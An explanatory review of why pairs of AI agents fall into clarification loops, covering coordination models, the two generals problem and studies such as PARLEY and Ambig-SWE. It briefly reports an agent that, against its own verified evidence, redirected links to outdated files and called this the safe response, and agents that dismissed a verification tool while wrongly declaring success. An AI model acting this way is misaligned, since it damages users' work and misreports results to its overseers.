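Even agents that correct themselves perfectly can fail to match if both do so at once. For example, a coder might start with seconds and a tester with milliseconds. After each exchange, each agent independently adopts the other's unit with probability p. They match only if exactly one switches. Each switches alone with probability p(1 − p), so the chance of a match in the next round is 2p(1 − p).

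| Chance p that an agent switches | Chance of a match in the next round | Average rounds to a match | Usual outcome of a failed round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 5.6 | Both keep their units |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 | Both keep or both switch, equally often |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 5.6 | Both switch |
| 1 | 0 | They never match | Both switch every time |

Very accommodating agents do as badly as very stubborn ones. At p = 0.9, about 37% of pairs are still mismatched after five rounds. A stubborn pair's trace would show the agents repeating themselves, while an accommodating pair's would show them repeatedly swapping units, which is one form of oscillating understanding. At p = 1, the swapping never ends. But if one agent always yields and the other never does, they agree after one round.

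Assuming independence may overstate how often the agents match, because two copies of the same model with similar instructions may tend to make the same choice. But a swap happens only if their decisions cross. If the agents take turns and the tester sees that the coder has already switched, the tester can stay put. Crossed decisions are more likely where agents work in parallel, as in CooperBench.

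Agents can be too willing to yield. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol, operating in the Claude Code harness, moved six sets of files to the correct storage location and checked the result. It had inherited notes containing false claims that it had made mistakes on such work before. The agent reread the evidence and confirmed that its own copies were current. It still redirected the links to the outdated copies, and described this as the safe response. One case doesn't show how common this behaviour is, but an agent that yields against its own evidence would have a high p in the illustration.

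Predicting the partner's next move doesn't always solve the problem, because both agents can do it. The coder should keep seconds if it expects the tester to switch, and switch to milliseconds if it expects the tester to keep them. The tester can reason in the same way. If each expects the other to switch, neither does, and if each expects the other not to, they swap units and still disagree. They match only when their predictions differ. For example, if the coder expects the tester to switch and the tester expects the coder to keep seconds, both predictions are correct and both agents end up using seconds.

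Learning from the last round doesn't necessarily help two agents agree. If both kept their positions, each may conclude that the other is stubborn and switch, so they trade positions and still disagree. Each may then conclude that the other is accommodating and keep its new position. They remain mismatched even though each updated its model of the other on good evidence both times.

### Understanding that is reached and lost

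In long tasks, agents may also reach a shared interpretation and then lose it, perhaps because the harness compressed the conversation or the model interpreted the same text differently on the next call.

A simple model has two states, aligned and misaligned. On each turn, a misaligned pair becomes aligned with probability r, the repair chance, and an aligned pair becomes misaligned with probability s, the slip chance. In the long run, slips and repairs happen equally often. If a is the long-run share of turns on which the agents are aligned, then a × s = (1 − a) × r, which gives a = r/(r + s).

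With r = 0.6 and s = 0.3, the agents are aligned on 0.6/0.9 of turns, or about 67%. An aligned stretch lasts 3.3 turns on average and a misaligned one 1.7, so the pair completes a cycle about every five turns. An aligned pair has only about a 3% chance of staying aligned for the next ten turns, which matters if the task needs one consistent reading throughout. An observer who sees frequent, successful repairs might still conclude that the agents communicate well.

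In this example, preventing slips helps more than improving repairs. Perfect repair (r = 1) would raise the aligned share to 77%, while halving the slip chance to 0.15 would raise it to 80%. Checks of understanding also go out of date quickly. If the agents confirm that they are aligned now, they have a 67% chance of being aligned two turns later, which is no better than the long-run average.

The values of r and s are invented and stay constant in the model. Real slips may cluster around events such as a memory summary, and measuring how often agents actually lose a shared interpretation would require recorded conversations.

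### Why agents cannot wait for certainty

Two agents may never stop clarifying if each keeps confirming until it is certain that the other has understood. The two generals problem shows why. Two generals want to attack a city together, and either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes attacking at dawn, but he can't rely on the plan until he receives a confirmation. The second general sends one, but he doesn't know whether it arrived, so he needs a confirmation too.

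The generals need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each successful message adds only one more layer. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, give a short proof, using two hikers in place of the generals, that no finite number of layers guarantees coordination. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so only one fewer may have arrived, which by assumption is too few. The sender therefore can't safely act, which contradicts the assumption that the number was enough.

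The economist Ariel Rubinstein turned the problem into a game with payoffs in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). Two players each choose between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action yields a gain only if conditions are right and both players choose it, and a player who chooses it alone loses heavily. Only one player learns whether conditions are right. If they are, her computer automatically sends a message to the other player's computer, and each computer confirms every message it receives until one is lost. Each message is lost with a small probability ε.

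Suppose one player's computer has sent a message and received no reply. Either the message was lost, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the reply was lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that her message was lost is therefore 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than half, and if it was, her partner has received one message fewer than she hopes. A player who has received nothing chooses the safe action. A player one step further along knows that her partner is probably in that position, so the safe action is best for her too, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. However many messages get through, both players choose the safe action, although both would gain if they both chose the risky one.

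Later work found that the result holds under some changes to the game but not others. *Faulty Communication* extends it to more realistic message timing and to more than two players. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players symmetrically, which lets them coordinate on the risky action if messages fail rarely enough.

People don't usually follow a chain of reasoning about each other's knowledge to its end. Bolander and colleagues tested 802 participants in a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen, but only if both arrive before 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't be sure the colleague will go to the canteen, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 can't be sure either, because the colleague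 may have arrived at 8:50 and have that same doubt. The doubt extends to every earlier arrival time, so the only strategy that rules out a mismatch is for both to always go to their offices.

Participants who arrived at 8:40 nevertheless chose the canteen about 90% of the time. When asked afterwards what time it would be safe to go, fewer than 4% correctly answered that there is no such time. The penalties for mismatches were severe, so participants in the main experiment kept an average of only $2.36 from a starting bonus of $10. Two players who always went to their offices with full confidence would have kept $9.80 each. But when both colleagues arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 80% of the time, so acting on incomplete knowledge could have been sensible if the penalties had been milder.

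The analogy with AI agents fails because the generals understand "attack at dawn" in the same way and doubt only whether the message arrived. In most multi-agent systems, messages do arrive, but agents may misinterpret them. Clark and Brennan make a similar distinction for people, between hearing an utterance correctly and understanding what the speaker meant. A harness that inserts the coder's exact words into the tester's prompt ensures only that the tester receives them correctly. Even when both agents can see the same log, they may interpret it differently.

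This makes confirmations less useful to agents than to the generals. The reply "received" proves to a general that the message arrived, but "understood" proves little to the coder, because the tester may have misunderstood without realizing it. However, the coder can remove most of the doubt at once by sending a more specific message, such as "30 seconds, which is 30,000 milliseconds", which would not help the generals. The coder still can't be completely certain, because it will also have to interpret the tester's reply.

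### Stopping when understanding is good enough

People face the same regress in conversation. If every statement needed a verbal confirmation, so would every confirmation. People can stop because they need only enough understanding for the purpose at hand and because, as Clark and Brennan point out, some evidence of understanding needs no confirmation of its own. In one of their examples, a speaker gives a book's identification number, "F six two". The listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener says "thanks very much". The thanks both shows that the listener accepts the number and moves the conversation on, so nobody has to confirm the thanks.

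For agents, the next piece of work can serve the same purpose. Once the tester sets its timer to 30,000 and the tests pass, another message about units would add little. Clark and Brennan also argue that people try to minimise their combined effort, so sending a rough message and letting the partner ask about it can be more sensible than spending a long time on a perfect one.

An agent needs a model of its partner to judge what is good enough. The coder has to estimate what the tester will do with the number, how serious an error would be and which misreadings are likely. If the tester only wants to check that the function returns a number, the unit doesn't matter. If the tester will use the value to set the waiting time on a hospital's live system, the coder should state the unit and check the result. A coder that doesn't know the tester's purpose may stop too early or keep explaining a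 point that no longer matters.

Two agents can also disagree about when to stop clarifying. Suppose the coder thinks a rough answer will do, while the tester wants the exact unit, the default value and proof that both are correct. The tester keeps asking, and the coder takes each question as a sign that its last answer was unclear, so it rewrites the answer. The two may already agree on every fact about the function. The exchange would end sooner if the coder had a better idea of why the tester was asking.

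### Does deeper modelling help?

Agents that fail because they model each other poorly might do better if they reasoned more deeply, about what their partner thinks they think. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) tested this in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game* by simulating pairs of agents, which were small programs with a fixed depth of reasoning, not language models.

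The agents play on a grid of nine tiles. Only the Sender knows where both tokens should end up. It moves its own token first and has to use its path to show the Receiver where to go. Afterwards, both agents learn only whether they succeeded.

A zero-order agent treats its partner like a coffee machine with unlabelled buttons, learning which action produces which response. Suppose the Sender moves right, up, left and left, and the Receiver goes to tile 6, which is wrong. The Sender concludes that this path makes the Receiver go to tile 6, while the Receiver concludes that it means any tile except 6. Both conclusions are reasonable, but they conflict. De Weerd and colleagues call this communicating at "cross-purposes".

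First-order agents can consider what a zero-order agent would do in their partner's position. Second-order agents can also consider that their partner is reasoning about them in the same way. The table shows the average number of failed attempts before a pair successfully communicated every goal.

| | Zero-order Receiver | First-order Receiver | Second-order Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order Sender | 771 | 49 | 290 |
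| First-order Sender | 221 | 139 | 108 |
| Second-order Sender | 258 | 52 | 144 |

Some theory of mind helps a lot. Two zero-order agents do worse than chance, and giving only the Receiver first-order reasoning cuts failures from 771 to 49. But if the Sender also gets first-order reasoning, failures rise to 139. In this model, the best response to an agent that reasons at a given order is to reason exactly one order higher. Two first-order agents each treat the other as simpler than it is, so both can predict wrongly. This resembles the coder and tester who each expect the other to yield.

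Human players tend to prefer short paths that pass through the Receiver's target tile. When Senders shared this preference, second-order reasoning became more valuable because the Receiver could assume that the Sender had passed through the target. A second-order Sender paired with a first-order or second-order Receiver then made no errors, since it could work out which paths the Receiver would find ambiguous and avoid them. The coder lacks this skill when it answers "the standard unit".

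In negotiation experiments, too, the benefit of theory of mind depends on its order and on how predictable the task is. In *Negotiating with other minds* (2017), de Weerd and colleagues found that first-order reasoning had limited value, while second-order reasoning helped agents greatly by letting them consider how to communicate their interests. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022), they varied how much changed from one game to the next. Agents gained little from theory of mind when the board, chips and goals stayed the same, because they could learn what worked by trial and error, but gained more when all of these changed. Two software agents that exchange the same kind of data every day might therefore manage with a learned routine, while agents that meet on new tasks would benefit more from modeling each other.

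*Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025), reviewing work on the same negotiation game, concludes that the benefits of recursive reasoning drop off after three levels. The simulations give each agent a definite order of reasoning, which nobody can directly observe in a language model. If the principle does carry over to language models, making both agents reason more deeply won't reliably end a loop, because one of them has to anticipate how the other actually reasons. That may be difficult for two copies of the same model if each assumes that the other reasons one level less deeply.

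## What do recorded conversations between agents show about loops?

Researchers have to work from recorded conversations to find out why pairs of language models fail to agree, and these recordings contain a lot of repetition. Agents resubmit answers that have already failed, echo each other for thousands of turns, and keep complimenting each other when no task remains. Only a small part of this repetition is clearly clarification, and nobody seems to have counted it.

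### Four puzzles with unequal information

The most useful recordings come from *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026), a Microsoft study of 400 conversations between pairs of GPT-4o agents. The pairs worked on four puzzles adapted from psychology experiments on how people cooperate, with 100 conversations on each puzzle.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Solved | Median turns when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
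| Tangram Reference | Sees a target row of four abstract shapes but can't place any | Places and submits shapes but can't see the target | 34% | 13 |
| Grid Coordination | Sees the grid and the target pattern, and can place only X | Sees the same things, and can place only O | 73% | 4 |
| Scene Comparison | Sees a scene with two objects removed | Sees the same scene with two other objects removed | 80% | 5 |
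| Map Task | Sees the map, the obstacles and the destination but can't move | Moves but can't see the map | 55% | 19 |

Overall, the pairs solved 60.5% of the puzzles. The agents took turns, with up to ten tool calls per turn to look at a screenshot, act on the puzzle or write to their partner. A conversation ended when the pair solved the puzzle or reached 30 turns.

People doing comparable tasks usually succeed more often. Hernandez and Wilson cite human success rates of 78% to 96% for describing abstract shapes, though those experiments used different formats. Hernandez and Wilson did not test one agent working alone with both agents' information, so the success rates don't show how much of the difficulty comes from cooperating. Some of it clearly has another source, because nearly all the errors in reading screenshots occurred on the grid, where both agents see everything.

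### Do long conversations go bad?

Pairs still working at turn 12 had a 37% chance of eventually solving the puzzle, compared with 19% for pairs still working at turn 20. Most of this drop has a more ordinary explanation than the one Hernandez and Wilson give. They infer that later turns tend to compound a misunderstanding instead of resolving it, which would be good evidence for loops if it were right.

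As a pair approaches the 30-turn limit, it has fewer turns left in which to succeed. If every unfinished pair had the same chance of solving its puzzle on every turn, a chance of about 3% per turn would produce the overall success rate of 60.5%. A pair would then have a 43% chance of eventual success at turn 12 and a 27% chance at turn 20. The observed figures are only six and eight points lower, respectively.

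Differences between the tasks may account for much of the remaining gap. Solved Map conversations took 20 turns on average, with a standard deviation of about three, so nearly all Map pairs would still be talking at turn 12 even if nothing had gone wrong. About 55% of them would go on to succeed. The published rates imply that pairs still talking at turn 12 on the other three tasks succeeded only about 25% of the time. Reaching turn 12 suggests that a pair on the grid is likely to fail, since solved grid puzzles typically take four turns, but it is almost no help in predicting whether a Map pair will succeed.

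Still, some conversations may deteriorate. To show this, researchers would have to compare pairs of agents on equally hard versions of the same task and check whether the chance of success on the next turn falls as the conversation goes on.

### What went wrong in them

Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o read all 400 conversations and describe each of the agents' errors in general terms. It listed 1,621 errors. They then grouped the descriptions by similarity of meaning into three clusters and split each cluster in two, so the number of error types is partly a design choice.

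| Type of failure | What happens | Share of all errors | Where it is more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual interpretation | An agent misreads a screenshot | 5.6% | Successful conversations (25.6% against 7.6%) |
| Spatial reasoning | A plan conflicts with the layout, such as a route through an obstacle | 6.0% | No significant difference |
| Progress tracking | The agents lose track of what they have tried | 15.1% | No significant difference |
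| Feedback integration | The agents receive a result but don't act on it | 21.2% | Failed conversations (78.5% against 21.5%) |
| Verification | The agents don't check their progress properly, or declare success too early | 34.7% | Successful conversations (89.3% against 70.3%) |
| Grounding | Messages are ambiguous, wordy or redundant | 17.4% | Failed conversations (62.7% against 42.1%) |

Failure to use feedback best distinguishes the failed conversations from the successful ones. By these percentages, about 70% of the conversations with it failed, compared with 15% of those without it.

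But a pair that solves the puzzle at its first attempt never gets a bad result to ignore. Failed conversations also ran for the full 30 turns, while successful ones averaged about 11, so failing pairs had far more chances to ignore feedback. This probably explains only part of the link, since ignoring feedback probably does cause some failures. Ignoring feedback still had the strongest link to failure in Hernandez and Wilson's statistical model, which allowed for differences between tasks but not for the length of the conversation.

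In an example from the Tangram task, Agent B submits the shapes C-B-E-F and gets feedback that two are wrong. It tries A-B-E-A, and again two are wrong. It then goes back to C-B-E-F, which the first round of feedback had already ruled out.

The two results ruled out many sequences. Each puzzle uses eight shapes. If the feedback counts wrong positions and the target has no repeated shape, 126 sequences fit the first result and only 29 fit both. For example, shapes B and E can't both be wrong. If they were, C and F would have to be right, and then all four shapes in the second attempt would be wrong. Agent B could have used the two results to choose its next attempt, or asked agent A to describe the second and third shapes again. Submitting C-B-E-F a third time would have given it no new information either.

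This is a loop, but it may not be a *clarification* loop. The two agents may have misunderstood each other, with A repeating a description that B kept misreading. Or B may have handled the feedback badly, as an agent working alone might.

An example from Scene Comparison comes closer to a loop. Agent B reports a pink flip-flop as missing, learns that this is incorrect, and reports it again. Meanwhile, agent A describes the remaining differences as "some items near the towel", which gives B little information. Asking which items A meant could have helped B.

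In another conversation, the agents understood each other well enough but were both wrong about the grid task. The verification tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents said the grids matched perfectly and blamed an error in the tool. A monitor that checked only for disagreement between the agents would have missed this mistake.

The judge's labels may also be unreliable, because GPT-4o was assessing conversations between copies of itself and may have missed the same things as a judge that it missed as a participant. It could also see the tool results, which showed how a conversation was going and may have influenced what it counted as an error. Hernandez and Wilson do not report comparing its labels with human judgements.

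### A prompt that reduced failures

Hernandez and Wilson then wrote an instruction for each of the six failure types and added all six to both agents' system prompts. Among other things, they told the agents never to resubmit a failed answer, to change strategy after two failures, to ask a targeted question when something was unclear, and to consider the problem from their partner's perspective.

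| Task | Solved without the instructions | Solved with them | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangram Reference | 34% | 46% | 0.16 |
| Grid Coordination | 73% | 80% | 0.42 |
| Scene Comparison | 80% | 88% | 0.26 |
| Map Task | 55% | 68% | 0.16 |
| All tasks | 60.5% | 70.5% | 0.019 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the instructions had no effect. The difference isn't significant on any single task, which isn't surprising with only 50 new conversations on each. The overall improvement is significant, but its size is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 18 percentage points.

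It is harder to say why the instructions worked. The agents received all six at once, and most of the instructions, such as "Never make more than one change at a time", would also help an agent working alone. Hernandez and Wilson did not test a prompt of similar length with general encouragement, and they don't report whether agents repeated themselves less. They also tested the instructions on the same four tasks in which they had found the failures. The experiment shows that a simple change to the prompt can probably help GPT-4o pairs on these puzzles, but not that better modelling of the partner was responsible.

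### Newer models

The PARLEY results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and may not hold for newer ones. Two studies from 2026 used more recent models, but neither allowed conversations long enough to test for long loops.

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of agents share a pool of resources over four rounds. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each agent had private projects that needed particular combinations of resources. In each round, each agent could send up to five messages before both made their purchases at the same time. If they asked for more in total than the pool contained, neither scored anything.

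The pairs failed in this way in 15.7% of rounds across 720 games. Both agents could see these failures, and they usually recovered, scoring in 83.3% of the rounds that followed one. In 81.7% of games, they reached the best possible joint result at least once.

They were worse at escaping a merely mediocre result. When two Qwen agents had fully compatible goals but had settled on a poor division, they repeated it in 31 of 51 cases, compared with 5 of 24 when one agent's memory was wiped between rounds. These are small samples from one model, but they suggest that a shared history can keep a pair repeating a poor choice. However, GPT-5 mini and Qwen reached the best joint result less often overall when memory was wiped.

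In *Communicating about Space* (2026), Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues gave two copies of a model different views of the same room. One copy had to answer a question and could consult the other for up to ten rounds. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 72% of questions correctly, compared with 95% for pairs of people under the same limit. The people's messages became more precise as they talked, while the models kept exploring without settling on a shared picture of the room.

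That is also a failure to converge, but the agents may not have been asking about the same point. On the hardest task, judging whether a map of the whole room was correct, even the best models did little better than guessing, and letting them reason before each message did not help. Clarification cannot supply a layout that neither agent is able to work out from two partial views.

### When nothing tells the agents to stop

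All the conversations so far were limited to a few dozen turns or fewer. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents talk for up to 10,000 iterations. One agent, the Designer, made suggestions, and the other, the Programmer, wrote code in C. The task was to "write a mathematical game of Fibonacci", the sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Basu and colleagues tried 12 combinations of open models and ran each twice, with similar results both times.

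- **One pair** had a correct solution from the first iteration and kept it to the end. Both agents were the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the largest model in the study.
- **Three pairs** started with a correct solution and drifted away from it after 3, 21 and 69 iterations. None of them returned to it.
- **Eight pairs** never had one. (The paper's abstract describes two of these as having drifted, but the detailed results say they never had a correct solution.)

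The drift usually began when the Designer raised a related topic and the Programmer took it up. Only 28% of the topics in the conversations were Fibonacci programs, while 25% were calculations of binomial coefficients and 25% were header files in C.

Some pairs settled on a wrong result. Two Gemma 3 agents ended their conversation with "Goodbye!" and "Farewell!" without ever producing a correct game. Two Qwen3 agents wrote C code that compiled every time but was never the program they were asked for. Anyone who checked only for agreement or for code that compiled would have thought these pairs were doing well.

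Repetition was also a poor guide to whether a pair had succeeded. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 repeated themselves for 9,730 iterations and never found a solution, but the successful DeepSeek-R1 pair also repeated itself, for 7,655 iterations. A pair that has the right answer can do little better than repeat it if the software keeps requiring another turn.

None of this should count as a clarification loop. The Programmer's prompt required it to reply with code and no comments or explanations, so it could hardly ask what the Designer meant. The task was also open-ended, which made "correct" partly a matter of judgement and gave the agents no natural stopping point. The study does show that a pair can lose a good solution without arguing about it, but one task, two runs per pair and a set of open models are too little evidence to estimate how often agents drift in general.

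### Loops with nothing to clarify

*Conversational habits.* Two models left to talk to each other often settle into a characteristic style, however the conversation began. Researchers call this an attractor state, a term for a condition that a physical system keeps returning to. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When two copies of the same model debated, their messages began much like those of other models but gradually became distinctive to that model. The same happened when the agents had neutral roles instead of opposing sides.

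These habits also spread between models. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and other models did so more when paired with it. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 drew flattery from their partners. Ko and Geiping also cite a 2025 Anthropic finding that in over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Agents in such conversations may repeat themselves for a long time, but they are not trying to settle anything.

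Simpler models fall into plainer repetition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected base versions of Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions. In 35 of 50 conversations, the output became repetitive within 25 turns. One conversation began with a remark about train stations at night and ended as a list of local shops and offices that the writer liked to visit. Each model read only the other's latest output and had no task, so the experiment is weak evidence of how current agents behave at work.

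An agent can also repeat an action because its memory no longer holds the result. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) examines data-analysis agents, some of which had their history compressed as they worked. With GPT-5.5, loops occurred in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and 70% of runs on tasks of eleven or more. Some agents mostly rechecked results still in memory, while others mostly fetched information again after compression had removed it. If a partner had supplied the lost information, asking for it again would look like poor listening.

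Some loops can run indefinitely because nobody wrote a condition to end them. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool that looks for such loops in an agent's source code. The tool reported 74 potential faults across 6,549 projects, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Fourteen were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. The most common fault, with 17 cases, was a retry without a limit. In one project, a planner kept asking the model for a plan until it received one it could read.

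The scan identifies where a loop could run on but doesn't measure how often one does. It also leaves out what Hou and colleagues call "purely semantic no-progress behavior", which includes clarification loops. Two agents that keep misunderstanding each other would pass the scan if they had a 50-turn limit. The limit would save money, but the agents would still misunderstand each other when they reached it.

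Shapira and colleagues deliberately started the longest exchange in this literature by setting two agents talking as a test. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or only about 6,700 a day. The agents turned the exchange into a joint project and designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, rather than repeating themselves.

The test was inspired by an earlier scare. Two agents had seemed unable to stop replying to each other, and their owner shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

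In another of the group's tests, an agent called Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began comparing notes with it. The other agent in the conversation correctly diagnosed the mistake but didn't intervene, and Flux sorted it out after about six minutes. Flux did have a wrong model of its partner, in that it believed in one that didn't exist, but the cause was the way the software labelled Flux's messages.

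### How to recognise a clarification loop

A reader who wants to separate clarification loops from all of these needs more than a count of repeated messages. Six signs together would make a strong case:

1. **One agent asks and the other answers.** Agents that echo or praise each other usually do neither.
2. **The questions are about the same point.** The wording may change each time, so someone has to judge the meaning. Five questions about five different objects are an exploration.
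3. **The task still depends on the answer.** This rules out farewells, and repetition after the work is finished.
4. **The next action shows that the misunderstanding has survived.** In the example of the 30-second wait, the tester would still be setting its timer to 30 milliseconds. If its actions are getting closer to what the coder meant, the questions are working.
5. **The earlier answer was still in the agent's input.** If the harness had removed it, asking again was reasonable. To check this, a reader needs the full prompt for each turn, because the messages alone don't show what the agent could see.
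6. **Nothing outside the pair is forcing the next turn.** A user, a scheduled job or a retry in the code can keep two agents talking.

Long, repetitive wording is not on the list because agents often write that way even when communication is going well. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compares people and agents in a game where they repeatedly identify the same objects. People shortened their descriptions by 47.3%, from about 29 words to 15, because they could rely on what they had already agreed. The agents' descriptions went from about 72 words to 69. A third full description of the same object would suggest a problem in a human conversation, but it may be routine between agents.

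Oscillating understanding is harder to spot, because a reader has to know how each agent interprets the point at each turn. An agent's actions show some of this. A researcher could also pause the run, give a copy of the agent the same input, and ask the copy what the disputed term means, keeping its answer out of the real conversation. It would be direct evidence of oscillation if the coder's answer changed from seconds to milliseconds and back with no new information.

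By these standards, the pair that returned to C-B-E-F is a doubtful case. The agents hadn't solved the puzzle and they repeated the wrong answer, but the published excerpt doesn't show either of them asking about any of the shapes. The excerpt from the pair with the flip-flop doesn't show this either.

No study appears to have measured how common clarification loops are. About half of the PARLEY conversations contained at least one grounding failure, but that category includes messages that were only wordy, and some loops may have been classified under feedback or progress tracking instead. MAST has a category for repeated steps, but it covers repeated work of any kind. Counting clarification loops might not require new experiments. The PARLEY logs include the full prompts, tool results and screenshots, so researchers could check those conversations for most of the six signs.

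## When should an agent ask its partner, and do agents ask too little or too much?

An agent should ask its partner a question when it expects the answer to improve its work by enough to justify the effort of the exchange. Clarification loops waste effort, but an agent that guesses instead of asking can waste a whole task. In most tests, agents often guess when they should ask, and many of the questions they do ask don't request the information they need.

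### What a question is worth

Decision theorists call the expected gain from an answer its value of information. Raiffa and Schlaifer and Howard developed the idea in the 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that can question a user, but the same formula works for a partner agent.

Let b(θ) be the probability the agent gives to an interpretation θ, and U(θ, a) the payoff from action a if θ is correct. Without asking, the best payoff the agent can expect is

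V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

where the sum runs over the interpretations. An answer y to a question q changes the agent's probabilities from b to b_y. The agent doesn't know in advance which answer it will get, so it averages over the possible ones:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent should ask a question q only when VoI(q) is greater than c, the penalty for asking. VoI(q) is how much better the agent expects to do with the answer than without it. If no possible answer would change what the agent does, VoI(q) is zero.

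Suppose the coder's function returns 30, and the tester notices that this could mean seconds or milliseconds and gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Acting on the right unit is worth 10 and acting on the wrong one is worth 0.

| Question | Expected payoff without it | Expected payoff with it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, answer understood perfectly | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| First question, answer understood correctly 80% of the time | 7 | 8 | 1 |
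| Second such question, after hearing "seconds" | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Second such question, after hearing "milliseconds" | 6.3 | 8 | 1.7 |

In the second row, the tester will hear "seconds" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and will then be 0.56/0.62, or 90%, sure that the unit is seconds. Otherwise it will hear "milliseconds" and be 63% sure that the unit is milliseconds. In both cases it acts on the answer it heard, which is right 80% of the time overall.

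After hearing "seconds", the tester has no reason to ask again, because even an answer of "milliseconds" would only cancel out the first, and the tester would still favour seconds. After hearing "milliseconds", it is much less sure, so a second question is worth more than the first was.

In 16% of cases, the tester receives the answer "milliseconds" and then "seconds", which returns its probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. If the penalty for a question is less than 1, the tester should ask again. Asking several questions in a row about the same point can therefore be sensible.

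These figures are correct only if the tester's errors are independent, meaning that misreading one answer doesn't make it more likely to misread the next. If it misreads the same way every time, the second answer always matches the first. After hearing "milliseconds" twice, it still has only a 63% chance of being right, but it will be 87% sure if it wrongly assumes that its errors are independent. The tester could easily repeat a misreading if the coder keeps replying "the standard unit", so it would do better to ask a different question.

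Overconfidence can also stop an agent from asking. If a tester is more than 80% sure that the unit is seconds, it gains nothing from an answer it understands 80% of the time, because it would stick with seconds whatever it heard. If it has never considered milliseconds, it will expect even a perfect answer to make no difference.

The value of a question also depends on whom the agent asks. If the coder has only a 50% chance of knowing the unit and would admit to not knowing, the tester's question is worth 1.5 instead of 3, assuming it would understand the answer perfectly. The tester therefore needs a partner model to estimate both the question's value and the burden it puts on the coder, including computing time and interrupted work.

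Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate these quantities itself. It assigns probabilities to the interpretations, generates the possible answers to a closed question, and re-estimates the probabilities given each answer. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. One alternative was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed threshold, which ignores the stakes. If the right unit were worth 100, every question in the table would be worth ten times as much, but the tester's confidence would not change.

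The method looks only one question ahead, so it can stop asking too soon. With a penalty of 1.1 per question, it would not ask the tester's first question, which is worth only 1 on its own. But a tester that planned to ask again after hearing "milliseconds" would gain 1.64 on average, more than the average penalty of 1.52.

### Asking too little

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents notice when a task description lacks important information. The researchers took 500 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, and had GPT-4o rewrite each as a vague summary. GPT-4o also played the user, answering the agents' questions using only the full issue and some related notes.

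In one experiment where the prompt required agents to ask questions, all six models solved significantly more issues, up to 74% more, than when they worked from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

In another experiment, each agent received either the full issue or the vague summary and had to decide whether to ask. The prompts ranged from neutral instructions to a statement that success depended on having all the details. Each cell below gives the share of summaries on which the agent failed to ask, then the share of full issues on which it asked needlessly.

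| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |

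Encouraging the models to ask questions helped Claude Sonnet 4 ask more selectively, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek ask less. Qwen asked no questions under any of the three prompts, although it solves about as many ordinary SWE-bench tasks as Claude Sonnet 4.

The misses may overstate the problem. Vijayvargiya and colleagues looked for questions only in the first three turns, so they could have missed an agent that read the code first and asked later. An agent can sometimes recover the missing details from the code, as Claude Sonnet 4 tried to do. The models are also at least a year old.

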